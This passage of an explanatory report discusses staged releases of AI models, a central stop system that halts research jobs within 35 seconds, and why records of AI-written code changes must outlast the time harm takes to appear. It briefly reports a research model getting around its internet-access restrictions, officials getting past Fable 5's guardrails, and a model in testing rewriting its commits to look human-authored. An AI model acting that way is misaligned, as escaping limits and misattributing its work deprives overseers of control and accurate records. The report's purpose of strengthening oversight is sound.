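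Developers often also release models to outside users in stages. CNA's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* reports that Anthropic limited its Mythos model to about 200 organizations from April 2026, then released Fable 5, a public version with additional restrictions, on June 9. The company's head of product management said that testing and feedback since April had shaped its approach, according to Jacobs in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to 20 partners at the US government's request and planned a wider release within weeks.

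OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, had a shorter first stage. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that some cybersecurity customers received it first. Within days it was available to all paying customers, according to The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

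None of these first stages was long enough to reveal a fault that takes ninety days to appear. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the oldest outcomes from the April preview were at most seventy days old. The stages also restricted who could use a model without limiting how much they used it. At the coding assistant's rate, 200 organizations would make 12 million changes in sixty days.

Fable 5 also shows how a pilot can miss a problem in the released system. Soon after the release, Anthropic suspended its most capable models in response to a government order restricting who could use them. NDTV Profit reports that the company believed officials had found a way past Fable 5's guardrails. The preview version didn't have those guardrails, so its two months of use couldn't have tested them.

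### Stopping quickly and finding out quickly

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that a job needs this system's permission to keep producing output, and that output ends within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. Separate systems take down models already released to customers.

In September, reviewers knew that a research model had got around restrictions on its internet access, but the run continued until someone shut it down by hand about 2.5 hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The new system, Control Room, shortens the time between a decision to intervene and the end of the output, but not the time before anyone has a reason to intervene.

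The coding assistant makes about 104 changes in 2.5 hours and less than one in 35 seconds. If evidence of harm takes ninety days to appear, stopping the assistant in 35 seconds instead of 2.5 hours reduces the total by only 0.1%, from about 90,104 changes to 90,000. If someone notices the harm within a minute, the faster stop prevents nearly all the later changes. In either case, the changes already in use stay in use until someone repairs them.

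### Records for later repair

The company has to find old changes before it can repair them. Suppose it learns on day ninety that a database command corrupts data. Without records of what each change did, engineers might have to inspect all 90,000, which takes 15,000 hours at ten minutes each. If the records show which 9,000 changes involved the database, the inspection takes 1,500 hours. If they also include the exact commands, a text search may find the faulty changes in minutes. The records should also include the model version, the request and any known copies of the code.

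Liu and colleagues used author addresses and similar marks to find AI-written commits, some more than nine months old. A developer who discovered a fault that took a long time to appear in one model's code could look for affected projects in a similar way and send each a fix. This method would miss code that people had copied elsewhere without recording its origin, and the projects' maintainers would still have to accept the fix.

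Records are useful only if the company keeps them for longer than the evidence latency. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days and then deletes it, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. It uses the data to detect new kinds of attack and reduce false alarms, not to repair old outputs. By day ninety, that data would cover only the latest 30,000 of the assistant's 90,000 changes, so the company would need its own records of the rest. Storing data for longer increases the privacy risk, and some regulated businesses require providers not to keep their data at all.

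Marks showing who wrote a change can also be wrong. iTnews reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, the model tried to rewrite its commits to make them appear to come from the human operator. The software that accepts changes should therefore record each change's origin itself, rather than rely on the model to do so.
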